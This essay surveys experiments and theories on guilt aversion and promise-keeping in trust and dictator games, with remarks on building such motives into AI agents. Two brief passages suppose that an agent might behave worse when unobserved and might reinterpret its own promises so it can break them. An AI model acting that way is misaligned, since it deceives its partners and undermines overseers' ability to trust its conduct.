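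Simple guilt also gives too much protection to a partner who expects too much. A passenger whose θ is above 1 hands over everything in her wallet if the taxi driver expects it. Battigalli and Dufwenberg concede that this may be unrealistic, since she might find the driver obnoxious and enjoy giving him nothing. In the logarithmic version she keeps some of her money, but how much depends on her sensitivity to guilt, not on whether his expectation was reasonable. In both versions, τ is a prediction, not a claim about what anyone deserves. Someone who predicts that the trustee will take can still think that he ought to cooperate. D'Adda and three co-authors have modelled a different motive, the dislike of falling short of what others think one *ought* to do.

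Often the agent is unsure what his partner expects. In the trust game he needs only the average of his guesses, because a truster who gets nothing is let down by the full amount she expected. Tipping is more complicated. Suppose the passenger thinks the driver is equally likely to expect 2 or 6. Each dollar she tips beyond 2, up to 6, costs her 1 and has only an even chance of reducing her guilt by θ. She therefore tips 2 if θ is between 1 and 2, and 6 if θ is above 2. Her uncertainty costs the driver money if she is moderately guilt-averse, but may earn him more if she is very guilt-averse.

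Harm that the partner doesn't notice can still cause simple guilt. A truster who gets nothing and blames the die has received less than she expected, and the trustee who took her money knows it. But if she never knew there was anything to expect, the guilt penalty is zero, so an agent who discovers that his partner is due a refund she has never heard of could keep it without guilt.

Bad luck alone causes no guilt under the full definition, because the agent couldn't have prevented it. But in the trust game, luck slightly weakens the trustee's reason to cooperate. One time in six, the die would have left the truster with nothing even if he had cooperated, so taking makes him guilty only in the other five cases. His expected guilt from taking falls from 10θβ to about 8.3θβ, and he cooperates when θβ exceeds 0.48, rather than the 0.4 we found by treating her average payoff as certain. If he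 infers from her trust that β is at least 0.5, the θ needed to guarantee cooperation rises from 0.8 to 0.96.

Guilt can also make an agent too cautious on his partner's behalf. In an example from Battigalli and Dufwenberg's draft, Ann chooses for Bob between a certain 5 and a gamble that pays 12 or nothing with equal probability. If Bob expects her to gamble, he expects 6. His average shortfall from that expectation would be 3 with the gamble and 1 with the safe option. Ann chooses the safe option, even though it pays him 1 less on average, because she gives no weight to anything he might receive above 6.

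### Shame, regret and remorse

In Battigalli and colleagues' framework, shame comes from other people's low opinion of one's character. A trustee might feel ashamed in front of a bystander who thinks he is selfish, even though the bystander lost nothing. He can also feel simple guilt without shame if nobody suspects what he did.

In the same framework, regret depends on how far the agent's own payoff falls short of the most he believes he could have had. A trustee who takes has nothing to regret, however guilty he feels, because 14 is the most he could have got. One who cooperates might regret the 4 he gave up. A truster who stayed out has to guess what she missed. If she thinks the trustee was 80% likely to cooperate, she believes trusting him would have brought her 8 on average, so she regrets missing out on 3.

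Remorse after an act can move people to make amends. Battigalli and Dufwenberg acknowledge in their survey that their model leaves out this effect of guilt. In the model, the agent foresees his guilt and weighs it before he acts. If the trustee could return some of the money after taking it, he would do so only if θ was above 1, since each dollar returned costs him 1 and spares him θ in guilt. But he could have worked this out before taking anything, so the model can't represent a trustee who takes the money with no plan to return it, then sees the harm he has done and decides to give it back.

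## Whether people act to avoid guilt

According to the guilt formula, a trustee is more likely to cooperate the more he thinks the truster expects him to. Economists have tested this prediction for more than twenty years. *Guilt Aversion in (New) Games* (Attanasi, Rimbaud and Villeval, 2023) lists 44 published experiments, over three quarters of which use trust games or dictator games. Researchers can fairly easily show that generous people think others expect more of them, but it is much harder to show that this belief causes their generosity.

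### The original experiment

Charness and Dufwenberg ran their trust game with 230 pairs of participants, and each pair played once. A trustee cooperated by choosing to roll the die. He chose before he knew whether the truster had trusted him, so the researchers got a decision from every trustee. To keep these choices private, they had a die rolled for every trustee, including those who had chosen not to roll. The truster learned only her own payoff.

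In some sessions, the trustee first got a blank sheet of paper and could write anything to the truster, or leave it blank. Many trustees promised to roll. In other sessions, the truster could write to the trustee instead.

After everyone had chosen, the researchers asked trusters to guess what percentage of trustees had cooperated. They then asked trustees to guess the average answer of the trusters who had trusted, which measured β. A guess within five percentage points of the truth earned $5. Participants didn't know about these questions beforehand, so the questions can't have influenced their choices.

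| Payoff to each from staying out | Who could write | Trusters who trusted | Trustees who cooperated | Average β of cooperators | Average β of takers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | Nobody | 56% | 44% | 54% | 40% |
| $5 | Trustee | 74% | 67% | 73% | 45% |
| $5 | Truster | 67% | 39% | 70% | 50% |
| $7 | Nobody | 23% | 25% | 69% | 42% |
| $7 | Trustee | 47% | 49% | 67% | 37% |

When staying out paid $5 and neither player could send messages, one player trusted and the other cooperated in 20% of pairs. Letting the trustee send a message raised this to 50% and the average β from 46% to 64%. In all five versions of the game, the average β was 15 to 30 percentage points higher among trustees who cooperated than among those who took the money. Charness and Dufwenberg saw this as considerable support for guilt aversion.

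Some of their other numbers support it less well. When trusters wrote the messages, the figures in the table imply an average β of about 58%, up from 46% without messages. Yet cooperation didn't rise; it was 39%, compared with 44% without messages. The samples are small, but this hints that a truster can make a trustee think she expects more without making him more cooperative.

The participants also don't seem to have reasoned as psychological forward induction assumes. When staying out pays $7, a truster who wants money should trust only if she thinks cooperation is at least 70% likely. Without messages, the trusters who trusted put the likelihood at 36% on average. The trustees guessed that these trusters had put it at 44%, slightly lower than the trustees' guess when staying out paid $5.

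Raising the payoff from staying out also reduced cooperation from 44% to 25%, even though trustees who had been trusted faced the same payoffs as before. Reciprocity could explain this, because trusting someone does him less of a favour if he would have got $7 anyway.

### The false-consensus objection

People tend to assume that others think and act as they do, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. A trustee who plans to cooperate may therefore assume that most trustees will, and that trusters expect it. His plan would then cause his belief about what trusters expect (β), rather than result from it.

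Suppose that no trustee cares what the truster expects, and that half of them cooperate for another reason, such as altruism. The cooperators guess that 60% of trustees cooperate, and the takers guess 40%. If each trustee also assumes that trusters guess about the same as he does, cooperators will report a β of 60% and takers a β of 40%. The researcher will find a 20-point gap, as large as those in the table, even though β did not affect anyone's choice.

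Charness and Dufwenberg conceded that their design couldn't rule this out. The effect of the trustees' messages doesn't settle the question either, because a trustee who has made a promise may keep it for reasons unrelated to β.

Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2007) avoided the problem in *Testing Guilt Aversion* by telling people what their partner expected. A trustee who sees that the truster has written down 60% has a reason to take that as her expectation, whatever he plans to do himself.

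The researchers began with a dictator game in Stockholm. Each recipient guessed how much of 120 kronor (about $15) the dictators would give on average, and the best guess won 100 kronor. Each dictator saw his recipient's guess, then went behind a screen and divided the 120 kronor. The researchers didn't tell recipients that dictators would see their guesses, because that would have given recipients a reason to exaggerate.

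The researchers then ran two trust games in Bergen with the same kind of disclosure. In one, the truster could send 50 kroner, which the researchers multiplied by five, and the trustee decided how much to return. The other was Charness and Dufwenberg's game without messages.

| Game | Pairs analysed | Correlation between the partner's expectation and generosity |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | 84 | −0.08 |
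| Trust game with multiplied money | 88 | 0.09 |
| Charness and Dufwenberg's trust game | 44 | −0.07 |

None of these correlations differs significantly from zero. In Charness and Dufwenberg's game, trustees who cooperated had seen an average guess of 42%, and those who did not cooperate had seen 46%. The 15-point gap in the original experiment had disappeared.

These experiments make a strong average effect unlikely, but they could have missed a weak one. For example, the result from only 44 pairs is compatible with a true correlation of about 0.2. In their 2007 draft, Ellingsen and colleagues called guilt aversion an unimportant factor in the three experiments. They concluded more cautiously in the published version (2010) that it is "smaller than previously thought".

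### Reactions that cancel out

An average correlation of zero could mean that nobody responds to expectations, or that people respond in opposite ways. Khalmetski, Ockenfels and Werner (2015), in *Surprising Gifts*, distinguished these possibilities by asking each dictator for many decisions instead of one. In a Frankfurt classroom, 191 dictators with 14 euros each said how much they would give at each of 19 levels of the recipient's guess. The researchers then carried out the decision that matched the real guess.

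Across pairs, the correlation between the real guess and the gift was −0.02, much as in Stockholm. But 54% of the dictators varied their gifts with the guess in a statistically significant way, compared with about 4% in simulations where gifts were random. Of all the dictators, 38% gave more to recipients who expected more, as guilt aversion predicts, and 16% gave less.

Khalmetski and colleagues explain the 16% by supposing that some people enjoy exceeding expectations. A gift of 4 euros is a pleasant surprise to someone who expected 1 but not to someone who expected 6. A dictator who likes giving pleasant surprises therefore has more reason to be generous when the recipient expects little.

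The same data confirm the false consensus effect. Before the dictators learned the actual guess, the researchers asked them to estimate what recipients expected on average. These estimates correlated at 0.44 with the gifts the dictators had chosen for a recipient who expected that amount. So Ellingsen and colleagues were right to distrust self-reported beliefs, though they probably underestimated how many people respond to expectations.

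Secrecy may have distorted these experiments, because a dictator who learns that the researchers withheld information from recipients may wonder whether they are also withholding something from him. Khalmetski and colleagues therefore ran another version in which recipients made their guesses and then decided whether to share them with the dictator. Recipients received 2.50 euros for agreeing, and 88 of 90 did. In this version, 43% of dictators gave more when the recipient expected more, and 15% gave less.

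Another worry is that answering the same question 19 times encourages people to vary their answers. *A note on testing guilt aversion* (Bellemare, Sebald and Suetens, 2017) compared three methods: asking people for their own second-order beliefs, showing them their partner's actual belief, and having them decide for each belief the partner might hold. The first and third methods gave similar results, which is some reassurance about the third, although they could agree because each has its own bias.

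When experimenters showed people the partner's actual belief, as Ellingsen and colleagues had done, and the partner expected nothing, people chose the kind action 43 to 65 percentage points more often than under the other methods. Perhaps they felt sorry for the partner. Whatever the reason, extra kindness towards partners who expect little would hide the pattern that guilt aversion predicts.

In trust games, guilt-averse and reciprocal trustees should react to a truster's confidence in opposite ways, so a mixture of the two could produce a correlation of zero. Engler, Kerschbamer and Page (2016) tested this explanation in *Guilt-Averse or Reciprocal?* and found little evidence for it. The doubts about the disclosure method still apply to the Bergen experiments, but the result from Charness and Dufwenberg's own game remains the best evidence against their interpretation.

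### Blame, personality and the brain

Some of what looks like simple guilt may be concern about blame. In another experiment by Khalmetski and colleagues, 127 dictators each saw their recipient's guess of how much she would get before dividing 10 euros. Some recipients knew the dictator would see their guess and others didn't, and the dictators knew which kind they had. Dictators gave 1.68 euros on average when the recipient knew and 1.01 when she didn't. Simple guilt can't explain the difference, because recipients' expectations were the same in both cases. But a recipient who knows the dictator saw her guess can tell when he disappoints her on purpose, and may blame him for it.

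Bracht and Regner (2011), in *Moral Emotions and Partnership*, found that about 10% more trustees cooperated in Charness and Dufwenberg's trust game when the truster would find out what they had done. An agent designed to imitate people closely might therefore behave worse when nobody can check on it.

Bracht and Regner also gave participants a questionnaire about guilt a week before the game. People who said they would feel bad about their own misdeeds were more likely to cooperate. The questionnaire didn't measure expectations about the game, so false consensus about those expectations can't explain this result. But guilt-prone people may dislike harming others, whatever the others expect.

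Other researchers have linked questionnaires more directly to the economic model. Bellemare, Sebald and Suetens, in *Guilt aversion in economics and psychology*, found that people's guilt sensitivity in trust and dictator games correlates well with their scores on a standard psychological test of guilt. A single question about how easily a person feels guilty helped Attanasi and colleagues predict generosity in only half of the eight situations they studied.

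Chang, Smith, Dufwenberg and Sanfey (2011) scanned trustees' brains while the trustees decided how much money to return. Some regions, including the insula, were more active when trustees returned what they thought their partner expected, and regions associated with reward were more active when they kept more. This fits the idea that people weigh guilt against money. But it doesn't show that the partner's expectation caused the choice, because a trustee who returned the money for another reason might also have believed his partner expected it.

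### High expectations and high stakes

The original formula doesn't seem to predict how people respond to very high expectations. In *The limits of guilt*, Balafoutas and Fornwagner (2017) found that dictators' behaviour fits guilt aversion until the recipient expects about half of the money. Beyond that point, higher expectations make dictators less generous.

Attanasi and colleagues cite two other studies in which generosity also first rises and then falls as expectations grow. They also cite experiments in which trustees were more inclined to act on guilt when they thought the truster was entitled to her expectations. A person who claims to expect nine tenths of the money may therefore get less than one who claims to expect half. This gives people some protection against inflated demands, which an agent with the original formula would lack.

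Guilt sensitivity can also vary with the amount at stake, although the formula treats it as fixed. In *Heterogeneous guilt sensitivities and incentive effects*, Bellemare, Sebald and Suetens (2017) measured each person's sensitivity at several stakes. Among the 60% whose sensitivity depended on the stakes, the average was above zero at every level but fell as the stakes rose. Experiments with a few dollars may therefore overstate how much guilt would restrain people in larger deals.

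### Fairness as a rival explanation

A trustee may share to avoid an unequal outcome rather than to avoid disappointing the truster. In *Guilt and Fairness*, Stringhi (2026) tested this by doubling the truster's initial allocation in a trust game. Guilt aversion and inequality aversion make opposite predictions about this change, according to the *Management Summary* of the study by VSE, a university in Prague.

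Sharing fell from 44.1% to 20.3%, and trusting from 34.4% to 14.1%. Stringhi concludes that the results support inequality aversion, in particular the trustee's dislike of ending up with less than the other player.

The experiment doesn't rule out guilt aversion altogether. Participants' second-order beliefs (β) fell along with sharing, and the guilt formula predicts less sharing when β falls. Predicting more sharing when the truster is wealthier also requires an assumption about how her wealth affects expectations. Forward induction is one such assumption, but Charness and Dufwenberg's participants didn't reason that way. Still, β and generosity fell together in Stringhi's results, and a dislike of inequality may have driven both.

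Attanasi and colleagues found instead, in Lyon, that guilt aversion was the main reason for generosity. Inequality aversion had less chance to matter in their games, because no choice could make any two players' payoffs equal. How much of people's generosity comes from guilt probably depends on whether an equal split is available.

### How common guilt aversion is, and how strong

The Lyon experiment gives the clearest estimate for games that resemble the trust game. It involved 96 trustees and four games, each with a truster, a trustee and a third player who made no decisions. In each game the truster could entrust the trustee with 2.50 euros from her own money or the third player's. The trustee then either kept 2 euros and passed on 50 cents, or passed on everything. The researchers doubled whatever he passed on, so passing on everything cost him 2 euros and gave somebody else 4 euros more.

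Each trustee chose what to do at four levels of another player's expectation, from certainty that he wouldn't share to certainty that he would. Averaged over the games, the trustees behaved as follows:

| Behaviour | Share of trustees |
|---|---|
| Never shared | 57% |
| Shared only when the other player's expectation was high enough | 26% |
| Always shared | 5% |
| Shared only when the other player's expectation was low enough | 6% |
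| Any other pattern | 6% |

The 26% who shared only when expectations were higher behaved as guilt aversion predicts. The selfish group may have been large partly because, in this game, a trustee who shared ended up with no more than if the truster had never trusted him. In Charness and Dufwenberg's game, a trustee who cooperates still gains from having been trusted.

In some versions, the trustee saw the expectation of a player whose payoff didn't depend on his choice. About as many trustees responded to it as in the other versions. This is surprising because, under the original formula, they should have felt no guilt toward a player whose payoff they couldn't reduce. Attanasi and colleagues conclude that people respond to what others expect them to *do*, even when the consequences fall on someone else.

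Trustees would give up an estimated 0.31 units on average to reduce another player's disappointment by one unit. Sharing cost 2 euros and could prevent at most 4 euros of disappointment, so a trustee whose guilt sensitivity (θ) was exactly 0.31 would never have shared. The average describes hardly anyone and is better understood as a mix of many people with little or no guilt sensitivity and a minority with a θ above 0.5.

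Estimates for other groups are somewhat higher. In *Measuring the willingness to pay to avoid guilt*, Bellemare, Sebald and Strobel (2010) studied a large, representative sample of the Dutch population in a game where one player makes a proposal and another responds. They estimate that responders would pay between 40 and 80 cents to avoid letting the proposer down by 1 euro. Ignoring the link between people's preferences and their beliefs (the false-consensus problem) would have doubled the estimate based on self-reported beliefs. Willingness to pay wasn't significantly related to the observed social and economic characteristics, so it would be hard to tell from them who is guilt-averse.

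The dictator games instead measure how much a gift rises when the recipient expects more. Among the dictators in *Surprising Gifts* who gave significantly more at higher expectations, an extra euro of expectation raised the gift by an average of 58 cents in the classroom and 36 cents in the later version. Under the original formula, the gift would rise by either a full euro or nothing. A rise of 36 or 58 cents might occur if people match modest expectations but stop increasing their gifts at some limit.

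There seems to be no meta-analysis of these experiments, and most involved students and small sums. The best evidence suggests that about a quarter of people were guilt-averse in the Lyon trust games and about two fifths in the German dictator games. If the shares were the same in Charness and Dufwenberg's game, guilt alone would not justify trusting a stranger, because both are below one half. The truster would have to be able to tell that the trustee was guilt-averse, or expect some other motive to play a part too.

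## Why people keep promises

In Charness and Dufwenberg's trust game, cooperation was much more common when trustees could send messages, and many of those messages were promises. Economists now refer to two explanations for this by the names Vanberg gave them in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008). In the expectation-based explanation, a promise raises the truster's expectations, and the trustee keeps it because he would feel guilty about disappointing her. In the commitment-based explanation, he keeps it because he dislikes breaking his word, whatever she expects.

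Either motive may feel like guilt. As Vanberg explains, the accounts disagree about whether the feeling comes from an outcome worse than the other person predicted or from failing to do what one was obliged to do.

### Two utility functions

Cooperating is worth 10 to the trustee on both accounts. If we again ignore the luck of the die, taking is worth:

- expectation-based: 14 − 10θβ
- commitment-based: 14 − *c* if he promised to cooperate, and 14 if he didn't

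The promise doesn't appear in the first formula, so it can matter only by raising β. He cooperates when θβ exceeds 0.4. In the second formula, *c* is a fixed cost of breaking his own promise, and β doesn't appear. He cooperates if he promised and *c* exceeds 4. *Promises or Agreements?* (Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues, 2022) uses the same threshold but allows for some moral cost of taking even without a promise.

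Suppose one trustee is averse to guilt (θ = 1) but not to breaking his word (*c* = 0), while the other is averse to breaking his word (*c* = 5) but not to guilt (θ = 0). A believed promise gives both of them a reason to cooperate, so we can't use ordinary promises to tell the two motives apart.

| Situation | β | Guilt-averse trustee | Trustee who minds breaking his word |
|---|---|---|---|
| He promises and she believes him | 0.8 | Cooperates | Cooperates |
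| He promises and she doubts him | 0.2 | Takes | Cooperates |
| He promises nothing, but she expects cooperation | 0.8 | Cooperates | Takes |
| She is relying on a promise that somebody else made | 0.8 | Cooperates | Takes |

A truster who doubts the promise would normally stay out, so the second situation arises mainly when she has no choice.

One person can have both motives, in which case he cooperates after a promise when 10θβ + *c* exceeds 4. If θ is 0.5, β is 0.6 and *c* is 2, the two terms are 3 and 2, so neither motive is enough alone but together they are. Evidence for one account is therefore not necessarily evidence against the other.

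The accounts also differ in how far a truster can rely on a promise. If the trustee is guilt-averse, the truster's doubts about his promise can be self-fulfilling. If she knows instead that his *c* is 5, she can work out by ordinary backward induction that he will keep his promise, so he promises, she trusts him, and both get 10.

She usually doesn't know his *c*, and she can't infer it from his promise. A trustee with a *c* of 1 will make the same promise, because breaking it is worth 13 to him and being refused is worth 5. The promise helps her only because it changes what trustees with a high *c* will do, so she should trust him if she thinks more than half of trustees have a *c* above 4.

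### Somebody else's promise

Vanberg separated guilt aversion from promise-keeping by switching players' partners. He recruited 192 students in Jena to play eight rounds, each with a different partner. In each round, two players exchanged short messages, and then a random draw made one of them the dictator. The dictator faced the same choice as the trustee, but in euros instead of dollars, and the recipient couldn't opt out.

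Before the dictators chose, Vanberg gave half of them a new recipient from another pair. These dictators knew about the switch and could read their new recipient's earlier conversation. The recipients didn't know whether their dictator had changed, so those who had received a promise had the same reason to expect cooperation either way. A guilt-averse dictator should respect those expectations even if someone else made the promise.

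Among dictators who had promised to cooperate, 73% did so when they kept their original partner, but only 54% did so when they had a new partner who had received a promise from somebody else. Their average β was almost the same, at 80% and 76%. When the new partner had received no promise, β was significantly lower, at 62%, but 52% of dictators still cooperated. So the dictators recognised that other people's promises had raised their new partners' expectations, but this made no noticeable difference to whether they cooperated.

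This is good evidence that one's own promise matters in a way that β can't explain. It doesn't show that expectations are irrelevant to promise-keeping, because every dictator who made a promise and kept the same partner had also raised her expectations. Perhaps people feel responsible only for expectations they created themselves.

The switch also removed any bond formed by the conversation. That probably matters less, because dictators who had promised nothing were no more cooperative when they kept their partner than when they got a new one. A third possible motive is concern about one's image. A recipient who gets nothing may suspect the person who made her a promise, so a dictator who never spoke to her escapes suspicion. Grubiak (2025) lists aversion to being seen as a promise breaker among the motives later researchers have proposed.

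### Expectations changed by chance

In *Promises and expectations*, Ederer and Stremitzer (2017) reversed Vanberg's approach by leaving each promise in place and changing what the truster expected. They had 280 UCLA students play a trust game in which the trustee first sent a message. The truster could then stay out, which gave each player $2, or trust him, in which case one of two devices was chosen at random. The reliable device let him give her something five times in six, and the unreliable one only one time in six.

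Both players learned which device had been selected at random, but only the trustee learned whether he could give. If he could, he chose among five levels of generosity, from keeping $14 and giving nothing to keeping $10 and giving $12. A truster who was sure the trustee would give $12 whenever he could would expect $10 on average with the reliable device and $2 with the unreliable one. The trustee had written his message before either of them knew the device, so his commitment was the same with either device. Each trustee said in advance what he would give under each device if he could.

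Trustees who had promised gave $7.08 on average with the reliable device and $6.48 with the unreliable one, a small but statistically significant difference. Among trustees who hadn't promised, the difference was smaller and not significant. Ederer and Stremitzer therefore proposed conditional guilt aversion, in which the guilt term counts only if the trustee made a promise. In the simplest version, taking is worth 14 − 10θβ to a trustee who promised and 14 to one who didn't.

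Conditional guilt, which people feel only if they have made a promise, would explain several earlier results. Vanberg's dictators had promised nothing to their new partners, and Ellingsen and colleagues found no response to expectations in experiments where nobody had made a promise.

However, the evidence for the "conditional" part is fairly weak. Trustees chose whether to promise, and those who did may have been the ones who care about expectations anyway. The effect of the device was significantly larger for them than for trustees who sent no message, but not significantly larger than for trustees who chatted without promising. The predicted effect also depends on whether guilt responds to the truster's initial or current expectations. The original formula uses what she expected before play began, which was the same for both devices, so it predicts no difference between them. Ederer and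 Stremitzer instead assume that the trustee cares about what she expects when he decides.

The effect was also small relative to the change in expectations. Trustees who had promised thought the truster expected $7.18 on average with the reliable device and $1.28 with the unreliable one. They gave about ten cents less for each dollar less they thought she expected. With the unreliable device, they gave about five times what they thought she expected. Guilt aversion gives no reason to exceed expectations, so most of their generosity must have come from other motives, which could include commitment and altruism.

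People differ widely in how sensitive they are to guilt. Ederer and Stremitzer estimated this for the 104 trustees who had promised in some rounds and not in others. Slightly under half showed no guilt. About a quarter gave enough to match what they thought the truster expected, and another quarter gave up some money to reduce their guilt without eliminating it.

### Varying both at once

Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2018) combined the two approaches in *Promises, Expectations & Causation*. In Rome, 192 students played Vanberg's game, but the chance of a switch was either 25% or 75%, and players learned which only after exchanging messages. A recipient who will probably get a new dictator has less reason to count on the promise, so a high chance of switching should lower β without affecting the promise itself.

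Making switches more common lowered β from an average of 80% to 65% among dictators who had made a promise and stayed with the same partner. Guilt aversion predicts that their cooperation would fall too, but it rose from 51% to 58%, though this difference isn't significant.

The evidence for commitment was mixed. When switches were common, 58% of dictators kept their own promise and only 28% kept somebody else's. When switches were rare, the figures were 51% and 47%. The larger gap appeared only in the last four of the eight rounds.

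Expectations did seem to affect dictators who had a new partner. Those who had promised something to their old partner kept somebody else's promise 47% of the time when β was high and 28% when it was low. This is nearly the opposite of conditional guilt, because they responded to expectations they hadn't created and ignored the ones they had created.

Some of these oddities may be noise. One group contained only 47 decisions and another 72. The researchers also compared averages across just six sessions, so a difference could be significant only if it went in the same direction in at least five of them. Such a test could easily miss a moderate effect. Vanberg's main tests have the same limitation.

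*Promises and partner-switch* (Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa, 2023) reports the first test of partner-switching in Charness and Dufwenberg's game, where the truster can stay out and only the trustee sends a message. Among the 226 students who took part, trusters chose to trust 76% of the time after a promise and 49% of the time without one. Half of the trustees who were trusted then got a new partner who had also chosen to trust.

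The four sets of results are easiest to compare for players who had promised to cooperate with their original partner. The table shows the share of these players who cooperated with their final partner.

| Experiment | Partner had their own promise | Partner had somebody else's promise | Partner had no promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanberg | 73% | 54% | 52% |
| Di Bartolomeo and colleagues, 2018, switches common | 58% | 28% | 27% |
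| Di Bartolomeo and colleagues, 2018, switches rare | 51% | 47% | 24% |
| Di Bartolomeo and colleagues, 2023 | 74% | 70% | 59% |

If only commitment mattered, the first figure in each row would be the highest and the other two would be equal. If only expectations mattered, the first two would be equal and the third would be lower. The top two rows look like the commitment pattern, and the bottom two look like the expectations pattern.

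The 2023 experiment also suggests that much of the apparent effect of promises comes from the kind of people who make them. Among trustees who stayed with the same partner, 74% cooperated if they had made a promise and 29% if they hadn't. But 59% of those who had made a promise still cooperated when they were switched to a new partner to whom nobody had promised anything. Either cooperative people are more likely to make promises, or people feel bound by their word even towards someone who never heard it. Ismayilov and Potters, who studied this question in two other studies, favour the first explanation.

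### Promises and agreements

Di Bartolomeo and colleagues attribute the conflict between their 2023 results and Vanberg's to how people communicated. Vanberg's players wrote back and forth, and either could become the dictator, so they could make an agreement in which each promised to cooperate if chosen. A trustee who sends one message and gets no reply has made a promise but not an agreement. People may feel bound by an agreement whatever the other side expects, but keep a one-sided promise mostly because the other side expects them to.

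Their 2022 experiment, which used Vanberg's game, again with 192 students, supports this idea. Dictators who kept their partner cooperated 59% of the time if both players had promised, 43% if only the dictator had, and 25% if neither had. The difference between 43% and 25% was not statistically significant, but only 42 dictators had made a promise that their partner didn't return. Of the dictators who had reached an agreement but then got a new partner who had reached one with somebody else, 40% cooperated.

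The distinction doesn't explain why the results with rare switches in the 2018 experiment look like an effect of expectations, since players wrote back and forth there too. *Moral Intuitions of Promise Keeping* (Ederer and Stremitzer, 2018) reports an experiment in which the computer delivered only some messages. Dictators kept 49% of their promises after receiving one in return, 45% after receiving no message, and only 21% after their partner explicitly refused to promise. So they may not have needed a promise in return, but they were less likely to keep their own when their partner refused to give one.

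### Promises that nobody received or believed

Schwartz, Spires and Young (2018), in *Why do people keep their promises?*, found that promises had no influence on the people who made them if they were never delivered, which suggests that commitment isn't just a private vow. In a second experiment, promises that arrived only after the truster had acted still had some effect, though less than promises that arrived in time. A late promise can't have persuaded the truster, so repaying someone who relied on a promise isn't the only reason people keep it.

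Ederer and Stremitzer's 2018 results are less clear on whether delivery of a promise matters. When cooperation was all or nothing, dictators kept 46% of delivered promises and 41% of undelivered ones, an insignificant difference. When they could cooperate partially, 73% gave something after a delivered promise and 53% after an undelivered one, but only 33 students took part in that version. The two studies suggest that *c* mainly reflects how much people dislike breaking their word to someone who has received it.

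Delivering a promise changes expectations as well as commitment, so these experiments can't show whether a promise still matters if the recipient hears it and expects nothing. Experimenters can't easily make a real partner certain that a promise is worthless, so Mischkowski, Stone and Stremitzer (2019), in *Promises, Expectations, and Social Cooperation*, used an imaginary case. They asked 783 people online to suppose that they had told a seller they would buy a product for $100 when they returned from a trip, then found it elsewhere for $85. Some had promised to buy it, while others had said they planned to but couldn't promise. The table shows how likely, on average, people thought they were to buy from the first seller.

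| What the seller believes | After a promise | Without a promise |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer certainly won't return | 37% | 10% |
| There is an even chance | 50% | 21% |
| The buyer certainly will return | 67% | 30% |

Promises mattered even when the seller did not believe them. Expectations also mattered with or without a promise, though somewhat more with one. In the trust game, this suggests that a trustee cooperates without a promise when 10θβ exceeds 4, and after a promise when *c* + 10(θ + φ)β exceeds 4, where φ is the extra guilt sensitivity from having promised.

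The stakes were imaginary, so people could claim to be honourable without giving anything up. The comparison may also exaggerate the effect of promising, because the other buyers had explicitly warned the seller not to rely on them. Still, this is the only one of these studies that isolates a promise the recipient is sure the promiser will break.

### What makes a promise binding

Philosophers have long disagreed about what obliges people to keep promises. Their positions correspond quite closely to the explanations the experiments test for what motivates people to keep them.

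T. M. Scanlon's theory, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), resembles conditional guilt. On his view, a promiser deliberately leads another person to expect something she wants assurance about, and so has a duty not to disappoint her. Her expectation alone doesn't create this duty. As Mischkowski and colleagues point out, Scanlon also denies that there is a duty to keep a promise that never led the recipient to expect anything.

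A test case for Scanlon's account of promising is the "profligate pal", a friend who has borrowed money for years, always promising to repay it and never doing so. He asks for more and promises again. You don't believe him, but you lend him the money out of pity. Because he has given you no assurance, his promise doesn't oblige him to repay you on Scanlon's account. Many people find this hard to accept, since his history of broken promises seems to excuse him from keeping this one.

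Practice-based theories avoid that result. David Hume argued that promising is a human invention, and that promises bind people only because of a useful convention. John Rawls added, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), that someone who willingly benefits from a just practice owes it to the other participants to follow its rules. The profligate pal used the practice of promising to get money, and its rules make no exception for listeners who doubt the promise, so he must repay the money.

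Authority-based theories, which Seana Shiffrin and David Owens have defended, hold that a promise transfers a right. The promisor gives the recipient the authority to demand that he do what he said, and she keeps it until she releases him. The profligate pal is bound on this view too, because a person can hold a right that she doesn't expect anyone to respect. These theories can also explain why an undelivered promise doesn't bind, since it is hard to give someone a right without telling her.

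Scanlon's critics also accuse him of circular reasoning, an objection Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace pressed in 2003. The recipient should believe the promise only if the promisor has a reason to keep it, but on Scanlon's view that reason depends on the recipient believing the promise. The same circularity appeared in the trust game, where a guilt-averse trustee keeps a promise if the truster believes it and breaks it if she doesn't. If the trustee also dislikes breaking his word, whatever the truster believes, then he has a reason to keep the promise and she has a reason to believe it.

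Even participants who imagined a disbelieving seller treated a promise differently from a mere plan, so Scanlon's theory doesn't fully describe how people think about promises. Survey answers can't settle what people ought to do, however.

### A motive that needs no beliefs

Commitment-based promise-keeping is not belief-dependent, even though a promise usually changes what people believe. Whether *c* applies depends only on what the agent said, whether its partner received it, and what the agent then did.

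Promise-keeping is easier to build and check as a motive than guilt aversion, which requires an estimate of the partner's expectations. The developer can work from a record of the agent's messages and actions, and an auditor or a partner can read the same record. Anyone who wanted to exploit a promise-keeping agent would first have to get it to make a promise.

Conditional guilt falls somewhere in between. The agent would have to estimate expectations, but only those of partners it had made promises to.

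The commitment-based motive also has weaknesses. It doesn't protect a partner who never received a promise, and an agent that expects her to trust it anyway does better by not making one, since it can then take 14 without breaking its word. A fixed *c* can also be too small. If every payoff in the trust game were ten times larger, taking would gain the trustee 40, and a *c* of 5 wouldn't stop him. Guilt, by contrast, would grow with the stakes, because the truster would expect ten times as much. A designer could make *c* proportional to the stakes or forbid the agent to break any promise, but an absolute rule would need exceptions for cases such as fraud.

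The designer must also decide when a promise no longer binds the agent. A simple penalty for breaking promises would make the agent keep one even if the recipient no longer wanted it to. Following the authority-based view, the designer could remove the penalty when the recipient releases the agent from its promise.

The hardest part of keeping a promise may be deciding what it covers, because people seldom mention every contingency. *Incomplete Promises and the Norm of Keeping Promises* reports a laboratory experiment in which people who had left a contingency out of a promise distorted their own beliefs so that they could break the promise without guilt. An AI agent that interprets its own promises might learn to do something similar, and its record of what it said wouldn't prevent that.

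## When a motive against one's own interest pays

A motive that lowers the trustee's payoff by 4 once he is trusted can still leave him better off if it is why the truster trusted him.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling illustrated the need for such a motive with a kidnapper who loses his nerve. The kidnapper would like to let his victim go, but he fears that she will lead the police to him. She would promise not to, but she would have no reason to keep the promise once she was free, and they both know it. Schelling suggests that she confess to a crime, or commit one in front of him, so that he could safely release her, knowing he could expose her if she talked.

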